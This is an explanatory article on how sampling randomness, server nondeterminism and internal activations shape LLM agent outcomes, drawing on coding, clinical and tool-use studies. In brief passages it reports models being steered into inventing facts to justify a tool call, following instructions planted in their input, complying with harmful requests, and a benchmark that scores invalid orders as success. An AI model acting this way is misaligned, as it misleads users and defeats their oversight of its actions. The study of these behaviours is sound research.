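A software-repair agent may run dozens of commands before anyone checks its work, and each command depends on everything before it. Repeating a task with the same agent shows how often chance changes the result. For two agents in an experiment with 60,000 runs, the result differed between a pair of runs on 10% to 20% of the tasks. Turning off the sampler's randomness did not make the scores vary less.

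### Sixty thousand runs

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from real software projects. The agents try to resolve the issues, and automated tests check their fixes. The researchers used three open-weight models: Qwen3-32B; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B fine-tuned for coding; and Mistral's much larger Devstral-2. A model needs a scaffold, the software that gives it the task and carries out its tool calls. They used their own minimal scaffold, nano-agent, and a fuller one, R2E-Gym.

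Each combination attempted all 500 tasks ten times at the temperature the model's developer recommends, and ten more times at temperature 0. The table gives the average share of tasks solved, with the standard deviation across the ten runs.

| Model (recommended temperature) | Scaffold | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (0.6) | nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
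| Qwen3-32B (0.6) | R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview (1.0) | nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview (1.0) | R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 (0.2) | nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 (0.2) | R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

The best and worst of ten runs were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart, so anyone who runs each agent once could mistake chance variation for a real improvement. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the study's median standard deviation of 1.5 points, reliably detecting a true improvement of two points takes nine runs per agent, and detecting an improvement of one point takes 36.

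Temperature 0 didn't reduce the spread in any row. The spread appears to have increased in four, but a standard deviation estimated from ten runs has an error of about 25%, so those increases could be noise. DeepSWE-preview's average score fell by 11 points on one scaffold and 15 on the other. The researchers conclude that random exploration helps this model, but greedy decoding's tendency to produce repetition could also explain the loss.

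### Counting the tasks that depend on the run

A spread of a few points understates the role of chance, because good luck on one task cancels bad luck on another when 500 results go into one score. Two other measures look at each task separately. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all $k$ succeed. If a task has $s$ successes in $n$ runs, then for $k$ of those runs picked at random

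$$P(\text{all fail}) = \binom{n-s}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}, \qquad P(\text{all succeed}) = \binom{s}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The estimate of pass@k is one minus the probability that all k runs fail, averaged over all tasks. The estimate of pass^k is the probability that all k runs succeed, averaged the same way.

If an agent solves a task in seven of ten runs, any five of those runs include at least one success, so the task counts as 100% in the pass@5 average. Only 21 of the 252 possible sets of five consist entirely of successes, so the task counts as 8.3% in the pass^5 average.

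Subtracting pass^5 from pass@5 gives the share of tasks with at least one success and one failure in five runs. For DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym, that share is 52.9% minus 15.5%, or 37.4%. The table compares this agent with Devstral-2 on nano-agent, both at their recommended temperatures.

| | DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | Devstral-2, nano-agent |
|---|---|---|
| All five runs succeed | 15.5% | 49.1% |
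| All five runs fail | 47.1% | 23.8% |
| Mixed results | 37.4% | 27.1% |
| Mixed results if every task were equally hard | 87% | 89% |
| Two runs disagree | 15–20% | 11–14% |
| Share of variance due to the run | 33–44% | 23–31% |

If DeepSWE-preview had had the same 34.4% chance of solving every task, 87% of the tasks would have produced a mix of successes and failures. The actual figure is far lower because the agent solved many tasks either almost every time or almost never.

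Even so, the count of mixed results exaggerates how unpredictable an agent is. A task with a 99% success rate has a 5% chance of a mixed result in five runs, and the chance keeps rising with more runs. How often two runs disagree is a better measure because it doesn't depend on the number of runs. Bjarnason and colleagues don't report it for these agents, but their figures narrow it down. For a task with success probability $p$,

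$$P(\text{two runs disagree}) = 2p(1-p)$$

$$P(\text{five runs are mixed}) = 5p(1-p)\,[1-p(1-p)]$$

A task is 1.875 to 2.5 times as likely to give mixed results over five runs as over two. If 37.4% of tasks give mixed results over five runs, two runs therefore disagree on 15 to 20% of all tasks.

Half the disagreement rate equals the variance in success between runs of the same task. This is a third or more of the total variance for DeepSWE-preview and about a quarter for Devstral-2. The task therefore mattered more than the run for both agents, though chance would account for a larger share on a benchmark of borderline tasks. These figures also include any variation from the servers and tools, so the sampler's share may be smaller.

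### Early splits and stable outcomes

Two runs of an agent on the same task usually diverge almost immediately. For DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent, the median first difference was at token 5 at temperature 1 and token 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, it was at token 9 at temperature 0.6 and token 32 at temperature 0.

A median of 5 doesn't require much randomness. A 13% chance at each position that two runs choose different tokens would be enough, and a model could easily reach that by having a few ways to begin a sentence.

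Some splits in token probability do change what an agent does. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) imagine a customer-support agent choosing a tool. It has a 64% chance of looking up the order, 20% of passing the case to a person, 14% of asking a question and 2% of denying the request. Sampling from these options would therefore make the agent do something other than look up the order in 36% of runs.

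Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs first differ within the first 1% of a trajectory, and they argue that these early differences grow into different solution strategies. But they also found that Devstral-2 on nano-agent got the same result in all five runs on 73% of tasks. Many of the early differences probably changed only the wording. Different approaches can also lead to the same fix, and error messages can help a coding agent correct itself. On the hardest tasks, results may be the same because every approach fails.

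One of their examples comes from Django, a web framework. The task was to let programmers loop directly over the pages of a Paginator object. In two runs at temperature 0, Qwen3-32B wrote the same first 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other.

In the "search" run, the agent guessed where the file was and looked inside it. It found the right file but inserted the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the "check" run, the agent searched the whole directory, found the right place for the code, and solved the task.

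The example has only one rollout for each word, so it can't show whether "search" was an outcome-changing token. If the success probability were 50% after either word, two runs would still end in opposite results half the time. Testing the effect of "search" would require resampling after each word. The failed run went wrong much later, when the agent chose where to insert the code.

### The same verdict for different actions

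Two failed runs count as the same result even if the agents acted quite differently. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared the actions themselves on MedAgentBench, a simulated hospital records system in which agents record measurements, order tests and medication, and refer patients. They gave 50 tasks to Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, both compressed to four-bit numbers, and ran each task five times at temperature 0.05 and five times at 0.7.

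At 0.7, Llama placed an order in at least one of its five runs on 43 of the tasks, and the five runs did not all agree on any of them. On 26 tasks, it placed an order in some runs and none in others. On 28, the runs disagreed about clinical content such as a test code, a dose or a measurement. One task was to record a blood pressure of 118/77. One run entered both numbers under the code for the upper reading, another entered 118 under the code for the lower reading, and a third entered 77 under that same code.

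On 22 of the 43 tasks, all five runs received the same failing verdict, so the score looked perfectly stable while the orders changed.

For Qwen3-4B, two runs of the same task produced different orders 8% of the time on average at temperature 0.05 and 29% of the time at 0.7. For Llama, the average rose from 33% to 78%, but these two figures cover different sets of tasks, because Llama placed orders on only 21 tasks at the lower temperature.

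The agents were weak, with pass rates of 18 to 31%. No agent succeeded in all five runs of a task while changing the substance of its order, so the study shows inconsistent failures and leaves open whether better agents also vary when they succeed. The benchmark may have added to the failures. It reports success for any readable order, including orders that the real records server would reject, so the agent has no reason to try again.

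### Why temperature 0 still varies

Greedy decoding makes no random draws, so the differences at temperature 0 must have another cause. In the Django example, the two runs diverged before any tool had returned a result, so the most likely cause is a tiny difference in the network's scores.

Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, 1,000 plus 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

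*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) shows that a server gets the same scores, to the last digit, when it processes exactly the same set of requests. A common explanation for varying results, that the many cores of a graphics chip finish their work in an unpredictable order, is therefore mostly wrong for language models.

Servers handle several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. The software divides up its sums differently for different batch sizes, which very slightly changes the scores computed for each request. The same request can therefore get different scores even if the server is deterministic, because a user can't control who else is using it.

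Such small errors matter to greedy decoding only when the top two tokens are nearly tied. If "hotel" leads "hospital" by 0.01 on the logit scale, an error of 0.02 in the gap reverses their order and changes the word chosen. At temperature 1, the same error moves each word's probability by only half a percentage point, so with the same random number it would change the word about once in 200 draws. Greedy decoding is therefore more sensitive than sampling to errors at near-ties, and a long trajectory has many chances to contain one.

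Horace He asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model wrote 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When He replaced the model's calculations with versions whose results don't depend on batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

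In their clinical study, Bellibatlu and colleagues found a similar pattern on a much smaller scale. They tested greedy decoding with two models and three prompts, with and without a fixed random seed, for 12 cases in total. When the server handled one request at a time, every case gave 20 identical replies. When it handled other requests at the same time, four of the cases gave two or three different replies. The differences were in the wording, and all three versions of the reply to a prompt about a deteriorating patient recommended the same urgent action.

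For agents, however, the variation at temperature 0 can affect results as much as sampling does. Among the 12 settings Bjarnason and colleagues tested, the largest gain from extra attempts came at temperature 0, where Devstral-2 solved 35.4% of R2E-Gym tasks in one attempt and about 60% in at least one of five. Rounding may not explain the whole gain, because the model ran on Mistral's own servers and the experiment didn't separate differences in scores from differences in tool results.

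### Deterministic servers

Making the scores repeatable slows inference. In He's test with Qwen3-8B, a job that took 26 seconds on the ordinary software took 42 seconds on the best repeatable version. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a larger slowdown on a shared server, where one request for repeatable output cut the whole batch's throughput by 56%. The paper suggests that this may be why developers mostly use deterministic inference for debugging and verification.

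Newer systems try to reduce the overhead. *CoRun* (2026) observes that most of the fast routines already give a token the same result anywhere in a batch, as long as the batch keeps the same shape, so it pads and schedules batches instead of replacing the routines. *Vosti* (2026) points out that the scores can also change when the server splits a long prompt into pieces or reuses stored calculations from earlier text, so these choices have to be consistent too.

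Temperature and repeatability are separate. Hydari and Iqbal explain that a run at temperature 1 can be exactly repeatable if the weights, input, numerical calculations and random number generator state are all the same. A run at temperature 0 may not be repeatable on a busy server. Two runs of an agent can also differ because a web page changes or a database times out, which no model setting can prevent.

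A perfectly repeatable run can still depend on luck. On a deterministic server, the Django agent would always write "search" or always write "check", but a rounding error might determine which, and different hardware could produce the other word. Running the agent five times with the same seed would give the same result each time, without showing how close it came to the opposite result.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against deterministic inference and in favour of keeping models' variability. But users can have both by making each run repeatable and changing the seed to get different runs.

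### More randomness without more ideas

Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* that a higher temperature doesn't necessarily make agents explore more widely, even if chance draws send them down different paths. They had three copies of a model talk to one another with no set topic, usually for 200 to 1,000 rounds, and used a separate network to measure how far apart the conversations were in meaning.

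Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 multiplied the vocabulary of Microsoft's Phi-4 by about 36, but the difference in meaning between separate runs fell from 0.45 to 0.02, on a scale where 0 means no measured difference. For a model the paper calls GPT-4-mini, vocabulary grew 21-fold and the difference between runs fell from 0.27 to 0.04. Each conversation also stayed closer to where it had started.

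Temperature 2 is an extreme setting, and much of the text may have been nonsense. The network that compares meanings could place all nonsense close together, which would make the runs look alike just because they were nonsense. The effect also didn't rise or fall steadily across the temperatures in between. The result is therefore weak evidence that ordinary temperatures narrow a conversation, but it shows that varied wording doesn't guarantee varied ideas.

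The runs at temperature 0 differed in meaning more than those at temperature 2. The three copies spoke in a random order in each round, which could have made the conversations diverge even without random token sampling.

Kong and colleagues tried 13 kinds of change, including different prompts, mixtures of models and training for diversity. None reliably widened the range of coherent ideas. Training for diversity made the runs differ more, but only because each produced its own repetitive and often nonsensical text.

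### What users can still control

Other commercial models besides Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-5 nano also restrict the sampling settings. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature, top-p and requests for token probabilities whenever a model's reasoning is on. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't allow users to turn reasoning off, so these controls are unavailable for both. Users can turn reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

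Anthropic tightened its restrictions in steps. In 2025, it still let users of Claude Sonnet 4.5 set either temperature or top-p. Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature, top-p and top-k, according to OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. For a model released in September 2026, Amazon Web Services' *Claude Fable 5.1* lists 1.0 as the only temperature a user may specify and 0.99 as the only top-p, and a request can't include both.

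Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite accept all three sampling settings but ignore them, according to the software developer Schmalbach, who cites Google's guide. A researcher who sets the temperature to 0 and gets a normal reply could wrongly assume that the setting worked.

Researchers can run a task on GPT-6 Astra many times and count how often the result changes, but they can't check whether two runs diverged because the leading tokens were almost equally likely or because the sampler drew an unlikely one. They can still set the temperature, save the probabilities and control the server when they use open-weight models.

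## Readings of the network before the tokens are drawn

Open-weight models also let researchers read the network's activations, the long list of numbers it produces at every token in every layer. If the activations at the end of the prompt already predict the outcome, later draws probably had little effect on it. Researchers have made accurate predictions this way, but that may be mostly because nearly every run of the same prompt would have ended the same way.

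### Probes and steering

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on activations. Researchers run a model on many prompts, record the activations $\mathbf{x}$ at one layer and position, and label each record with what the model went on to do. They then fit a list of weights $\mathbf{w}$, and the probe's estimate for a new prompt is

$$\hat y = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}}}$$

An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about the outcome. It doesn't show that the network uses that information.

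Steering tests whether changing the activations changes the outcome. Researchers average the activations from runs with one outcome, subtract the average from runs with the other, and add a multiple $\alpha$ of the difference $\mathbf{v}$ while the model writes:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\mathbf{v}$$

If this changes the outcome much more often than an equally large push in an unrelated direction, the direction matters to the behaviour.

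Three of the studies below score their probes by AUROC, also written AUC. This is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a random case with the outcome than to a random case without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

AUROC can hide a lot of chance. Before the first draw, the activations are the same in every run of a prompt, apart from rounding, so a probe has to give all those runs the same score. If half of them end in a tool call, no probe can be right more than half the time. Now suppose that a fraction $f$ of prompts are coin flips like this, and that the rest always end the same way, half with a tool call and half without. The best possible probe then has

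$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \frac{f^2}{2}$$

With 30% coin flips, that is 0.955.

### Decisions that a probe can read in advance

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) used probes to predict whether a model would call a tool. They tested two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two benchmarks. When2Call includes requests that need a tool, requests the model can answer directly, and requests that lack information or that no available tool can handle. The other benchmark, drawn from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), mixes simple tool tasks with requests that don't match the available tools.

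Just before the first reasoning token, the probe's AUROC was above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark and above 0.90 in the fourth. The paper calls this "very high confidence", but AUROC measures how well the probe ranks examples, so a score of 0.90 doesn't mean the probe was right 90% of the time. About 57% of When2Call's reference answers are tool calls, but the probe was predicting the models' own choices, and the paper doesn't report how those were split. An uneven split alone wouldn't raise the AUROC.

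Some When2Call prompts also come with an empty list of tools, so a probe could do well on them just by detecting that the list is empty.

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) made similar predictions for yes-or-no questions. They tested five instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, sampling at temperature 0.7. The table gives their results, averaged over the five models, and shows how much reasoning improved accuracy on each task.

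| Task | Accuracy gain from reasoning | AUROC before reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Is this social behaviour acceptable? | −0.2 points | 0.996 |
| Does this statement contain an anachronism? | +1.2 points | 0.996 |
| Is this statement about sport plausible? | +9.4 points | 0.910 |
| Does this conclusion follow logically? | +9.7 points | 0.748 |

Where reasoning made no difference to accuracy, the probes predicted the answer almost perfectly in advance. Under the same simple assumptions as before, an AUROC of 0.996 means that at most about 9% of the questions could have been coin flips. The logic answers were much harder to predict, probably because the models needed the written steps to work them out.

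An answer that a probe can predict in advance can still change if the reasoning is altered. When Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. When they replaced it with reasoning that contained a mistake, more than half of the answers on the anachronism task changed in every model. The answers were therefore predictable partly because the models seldom write text that would lead them to a different answer.

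Larger models show a similar divide between easy and hard questions. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. On MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice exam that mainly tests recall, probes could often read the model's final answer from the start of its reasoning. On the harder science questions of GPQA-Diamond, the probes started near chance and improved gradually. Stopping the model once a probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

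### Pushing the decision the other way

Esakkiraja and colleagues then steered the models towards or away from a tool call. The table shows how often the decision changed at the strongest setting, with 100 examples for each direction.

| Model | Benchmark | Steered away from a call | Steered towards a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B | BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | When2Call | 11% | 21% |
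| GLM-Z1-9B | BFCL | 58% | 79% |

In one example, a user asks Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but the only tool sets the volume. Without steering, the model responds that it can't play the song, but with steering it generates reasoning that leads it to set the volume to 100. Two other language models classified how the responses had changed. They agreed on 58 When2Call cases in which steering caused Qwen3-4B to make a call, and 53 of these involved invented facts or assumptions that supported the call.

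This shows that the direction can affect the decision. But the researchers kept adding the vector while the model wrote, including when it reached the tool call, so the result doesn't show that the decision was made before the reasoning began. Cox and colleagues steered in the same way and acknowledge that their steering may have partly changed the final answer directly. In the one reasoning model they tested, probes had some success but steering rarely changed the answer.

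As a control, Esakkiraja and colleagues steered with a vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task, and it changed no decisions. This is also a rough test of how much the decisions depended on chance. Steering in any direction would probably change some of the wording, so if many of the prompts had been close calls, some decisions should have flipped. The benchmarks therefore probably contained few close calls, which would help to explain the high AUROCs.

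### Decisions that form during reasoning

About 5% of the way through the reasoning, the tool-call probes' AUROC dipped, but it recovered to nearly 1 by the end. Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that reasoning introduces uncertainty as the model checks its choice, but they didn't test this.

The dip may instead come from the token positions the probes read. The last token before reasoning is the same in every prompt, while the token 5% of the way through the reasoning could be a comma in one run and a verb in another. Boppana and colleagues found that ordinary linear probes performed near chance at arbitrary points in long reasoning. Their successful probes combined activations from many tokens using learned weights.

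The early and late readings of the tool decision agreed more than 80% of the time. In the remaining cases, the decision may have changed during reasoning, or the early probe may have been wrong.

In other tasks, a probe may find little before the model starts reasoning. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) had Qwen3-8B follow a group conversation and decide whether to speak or stay silent. Before the model reasoned, a probe predicted the decision with an AUROC of 0.664, hardly better than the 0.631 from a classifier that saw only the words of the conversation. After reasoning, the AUROC was 0.976.

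The activations contained information about the situation from the start. Each conversation had one of five kinds of gap, such as a factual error or an undefined concept. Before the model began reasoning, a probe identified the kind of gap correctly 51% of the time, compared with 20% by chance and about 29% for probes trained on shuffled labels. By the end of the reasoning, accuracy had fallen to 34%. The network seems to represent the situation before it represents how to respond.

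The decision was no easier to read three-quarters of the way through the reasoning than at the beginning, and became easier only after that. However, a probe at the end may just detect a conclusion that the model has already written, and this test used only 196 examples and four positions. Mendi and Bent did find a modest early signal in full conversations, unlike the shortened ones used for the main test.

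When the model was fine-tuned to decide without reasoning, its decision could be read almost perfectly from the prompt, with an AUROC of 0.997. A network of the same design can therefore make this kind of decision before any token is drawn, if it is trained to.

A probe's failure to read the reasoning model's decision in advance doesn't show that the decision depends on chance. When Mendi and Bent trained the model by reinforcement learning, with eight attempts per prompt at temperature 0.8, all eight earned the same reward on about 15 prompts in 16. The model was choosing between speaking and staying silent, so equal rewards generally meant that the attempts had made the same decision. Reasoning can work like long division, which gives the same result every time even though the result isn't available at the start.

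This agreement mostly disappeared in a longer training run with 16 attempts per prompt at temperature 1, where only about 3 prompts in 16 gave the same reward every time. Doubling the number of attempts alone can't explain the drop, because at least 88% of prompts should still have done so. The higher temperature probably explains much of the rest, although the longer training may also have changed the model.

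### The point of commitment

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) studied when further reasoning stops making a difference. They gave gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma-4-26B mathematics, logic and science problems, cut off the reasoning after each sentence, and made the model answer immediately. They recorded the model's confidence in its answer at each cut, and they call the sentence with the largest increase the commitment boundary.

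Confidence usually rose abruptly. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Scalena and colleagues kept only runs in which reasoning raised confidence by at least 50 percentage points, so every run had to include a rise, but it could have been gradual.

Where the boundary fell depended mainly on the model. Gemma often reached it after 13% to 23% of its reasoning tokens and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. After the boundary, the models generated more text checking or questioning their work, but the answer they gave when interrupted rarely changed.

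Scalena and colleagues also altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to AIME problems. When they changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, the model kept its answer in 95% of cases, compared with 61% when they changed 20% of those before it. When they changed half the numbers, the model kept its answer in 72% of cases for changes after the boundary and 27% for changes before it.

The model had an easier test when the researchers altered numbers after the boundary, because it could still read the intact earlier reasoning, which was enough to produce the answer. When they altered the earlier numbers, they also removed everything after the boundary, so the model had no later text to help it recover. The later text still had some influence, since 28% of answers changed when half of its numbers were wrong.

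A forced answer also doesn't show when the odds of the outcome were settled. In the base-16 problem from *Thought Anchors*, forcing an answer at the decisive sentence didn't reveal that sentence's importance, because the model did the calculation later. The commitment boundary may often mark the point where the model has finished working out an answer that earlier sentences had already made likely.

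The boundary could also mark a point where the outcome is still open. The researchers locate it in a finished run, so they don't know whether fresh continuations from the same sentence would reach the same answer. They acknowledge that taking only the most probable answer at each cut hides changes in the odds that don't change which answer is most probable.

When gpt-oss-20b solved the same mathematics problem in independent runs, its confident but temporary guesses had a median overlap of 71% between runs and appeared at similar points in the reasoning. The token draws changed the text, but many runs made the same mistakes before reaching an answer.

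The wording of a model's answer may matter less than its internal state. *Thought Anchors* found that sentences expressing uncertainty could influence the outcome, but *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports only a modest effect from rewriting a proposed answer in more confident or more hesitant language. Strong steering reduced models' commitment to an answer more than changes to the text did, although adding a confident sentence was the most effective way to increase it.

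### Planning ahead

Some networks represent words well before they output them. Esakkiraja and colleagues recount a 2025 finding by Anthropic researchers that Claude plans rhyme words before completing a line of poetry.

Later work by Hanna and Ameisen sets a stricter test for planning, requiring that an internal representation affect both a future word and the words that lead up to it. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ability to plan grows with model size and that even mid-sized models have it for rhyming couplets.

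If the network has already planned the last word of a line, the draws leading up to that word may change the wording without changing the rhyme. But the plan depends on earlier draws, which determined the word the line has to rhyme with. And if two rhymes are likely, a draw in the middle of the line could still determine which one appears.

### Prompts that could go either way

A better test would use only prompts where repeated runs end differently. Before the first token, a good probe should predict how often each outcome occurs, such as a refusal in 40% of runs. Later in a run, it should predict that run's outcome more accurately than the prompt's average rate does. None of these studies reports a separate score for such prompts.

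Kortukov and colleagues ran four reasoning models ten times on each prompt at temperature 1 and tested six behaviours, including refusing harmful requests and preferring a smaller reward now to a larger one later. Depending on the model and behaviour, 23% to 88% of prompts produced the behaviour in some runs but not others. Some of these prompts still strongly favoured one outcome, since a prompt that leads to the same behaviour 95% of the time has a 40% chance of a mixed result in ten runs.

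The researchers then resampled from the end of every sentence to estimate how likely the behaviour was from there, and trained linear probes to predict that likelihood. On new prompts, the probes were right 64% to 91% of the time about whether the behaviour was more likely than not. Their estimates were typically off by 10 to 20 percentage points for behaviours such as refusal, and by 20 to 30 points for the multiple-choice questions.

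Some of that error comes from the resampling. With ten rollouts, even a perfect probe would appear to be off by 12 points on average when the true odds are 50/50. But the scores combine prompts that nearly always get the same outcome with prompts whose outcome varies between runs. A probe could therefore score well overall by identifying the prompts that nearly always lead to refusal, without detecting anything that changes between two runs of the same prompt.

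Another experiment in the paper gives indirect evidence that the probes detect such changes. At each step, the model wrote ten candidate sentences, and a slightly more complex probe chose the one that made the behaviour look most or least likely. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B normally preferred the immediate reward in 46% of runs. This fell to 5% when the probe chose sentences against that behaviour and rose to 89% when it chose sentences in favour. All ten candidates followed the same text, so the probe must have distinguished between continuations of a single prompt.

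The researchers changed neither the weights nor the activations, so the model's own distribution contained sentences that led to very different behaviour. But ordinary sampling wouldn't favour one behaviour so consistently, and the probe may sometimes have picked sentences that openly stated a choice. The effect was also smaller in other cases. Qwen3-14B followed instructions planted in its input in 79% of runs, and selection changed this only to 73% or 88%.

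One pair of responses suggests that the odds of compliance can change as early as the first sentence. DeepSeek complied with a harmful request 70% of the time after an opening sentence that began "Okay, so I need to" and 40% of the time after one that began "Alright, so I need to". The gap is only about 2.4 standard errors, even with the 30 rollouts per sentence that the paper's appendix lists for this model, and the researchers chose the example to illustrate their point.

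In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the whole outcome distribution at each token. They trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B's activations for ten algebra questions and measured the divergence between the predicted and resampled distributions, where zero is a perfect match. The divergence was 0.11 with the model's own activations and 0.19 with those of another small model, Gemma-2-2B, reading the same text. Always predicting equal odds gave 1.53.

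Llama's activations may therefore contain information about its future answers that isn't obvious from the text. But Zur and colleagues tested the probes on held-out tokens from the same solutions. Neighbouring tokens usually have similar outcome distributions, so a probe could do well by identifying a token's approximate position in a solution it was trained on. Llama's activations may also simply represent the text better than those of the smaller Gemma model.

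For their steering experiment, they did choose divided prompts, four questions on which the model's most common answer appeared in only four to six of ten runs. In one, a shopkeeper sells a book for 27.50 at a 10% profit, and the model must find the percentage profit or loss if the price is 25.75. The book cost 25, so the answer is a 3% profit.

At token 114, the model wrote that it would calculate the "loss". The outcome distribution shifted sharply from the right answer to a 3% loss, much like the single-token changes that Bigelow and colleagues found in GPT-3.5. Steering could often produce the right answer before that token, but its success rate fell almost to zero afterwards. Even a probe that read the odds correctly just before the token could not have predicted which word the sampler would draw.

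## What it means to say the network or the sampler chose

In the shopkeeper problem, Llama-3.2-3B's answer went wrong at the word "loss". The network assigned that word a probability, and the sampler drew it. Researchers attribute a choice like this to the network, the sampler or both together, often without giving reasons. Part of the disagreement is about the word "chose", which has several meanings.

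### The case for the network

The sampler follows the same rule whatever the options mean, whether they are two spellings or two doses of a drug. Replacing it with another correct sampler leaves every answer as common as before, while replacing the network changes the answers. On this view, the network has chosen once it has set the probabilities.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) measures a model's choice from its token probabilities. It gives models pairs of moral scenarios labeled "1" and "2", so that a single token expresses the whole choice, then rescales the probabilities of the two labels to add up to 1. If "1" had a probability of 0.54 and "2" had 0.36, for example, the choice would be 60% for "1" and 40% for "2". Researchers have to estimate such figures for human participants from repeated trials.

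The method works because the model gives the label without reasoning first. When a model reasons before answering, the probabilities of the final label depend on which reasoning tokens the sampler drew. Calling a 60/40 split a choice is also odd, since we would normally say that a person who leans 60/40 hasn't chosen yet.

### The case for the sampler

A draw leaves only one of several possible texts. *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) attributes the choice of each word to the chatbot built on top of the model, and Hydari and Iqbal write that the decoder, their name for the sampler, selects the next token.

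Saying that the sampler chooses every token accurately describes the software. But it also means that the sampler chose "Paris" after "The capital of France is", even though the network gave that word nearly all the probability.

Bigelow and colleagues argue that if trivial words can change the course of a story, models may not plan their responses and may be "effectively deciding" the outcome as the sampler draws each token. A person who mistakenly says "hole" instead of "hotel" is unlikely to change the story to fit, but a model might continue with a story about a hole. They acknowledge that a hidden chain of thought could make a difference.

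This suggestion is about when the outcome is settled, so it gives no reason to credit the outcome to the sampler rather than the network. It can't hold for every task, because probes can predict some decisions before the sampler draws the first token.

### The case for the whole system

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) compares a chatbot to an improvising performer. The chatbot starts with many possible characters and narrows them down as the conversation goes on, whereas an actor with a script knows the character in advance. The paper describes the characters that still fit as in "superposition", and each draw by the sampler as a collapse to one token.

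In a game of 20 questions, a user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks it yes-or-no questions, then gives up and asks what the object was. The chatbot names something that fits all its earlier answers. If the user regenerates the last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. This couldn't happen if the chatbot had settled on an object at the start.

The test works in only one direction, because a model with a very narrow distribution might name the same object every time without having settled on it earlier. Shanahan and colleagues were writing mainly about base models, and post-training usually narrows the distribution. They also note that a chatbot could commit to an object by writing it down in a hidden monologue.

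They define the simulator, the system that produces these characters, as the base model combined with repeated sampling and a suitable user interface. *Heads or Tails* (2025) similarly defines a language model as a probability distribution paired with a sampling function, and treats the random numbers as separate causes, alongside the input text.

The argument for attributing the choice to the network and the sampler together is that neither can act alone. The network's probability distribution can't lead to an action, such as deleting a file, until the sampler picks tokens from it. The sampler's random number, say 0.37, doesn't correspond to any token until the network has assigned probabilities.

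*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that the network can take over the sampler's job of turning a random number into a choice, as long as the number comes from outside the network. Models were poor at sampling from a given distribution by themselves, but powerful ones could do it when they received random seeds. If the seed is in the prompt and decoding is greedy, the randomness comes from the prompt and the sampler adds none.

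It is hard to disagree that the whole system produces the result, but this is equally true of forced and open tokens, so it doesn't tell us how much the sampler's draw mattered. Shanahan and colleagues also don't think the simulator chooses as a person does. They say it has no agency, beliefs or goals of its own.

A model's probability of behaving a certain way can be stable even when sampling makes its replies inconsistent. For example, a model might refuse a request in 40% of runs this week and 40% next week. *Position* (2025), which argues against treating language-model agents as normal agents, says that random sampling makes it hard to find the stable traits we expect an agent to have, but a steady tendency to refuse could be one such trait.

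### Four tests of a choice

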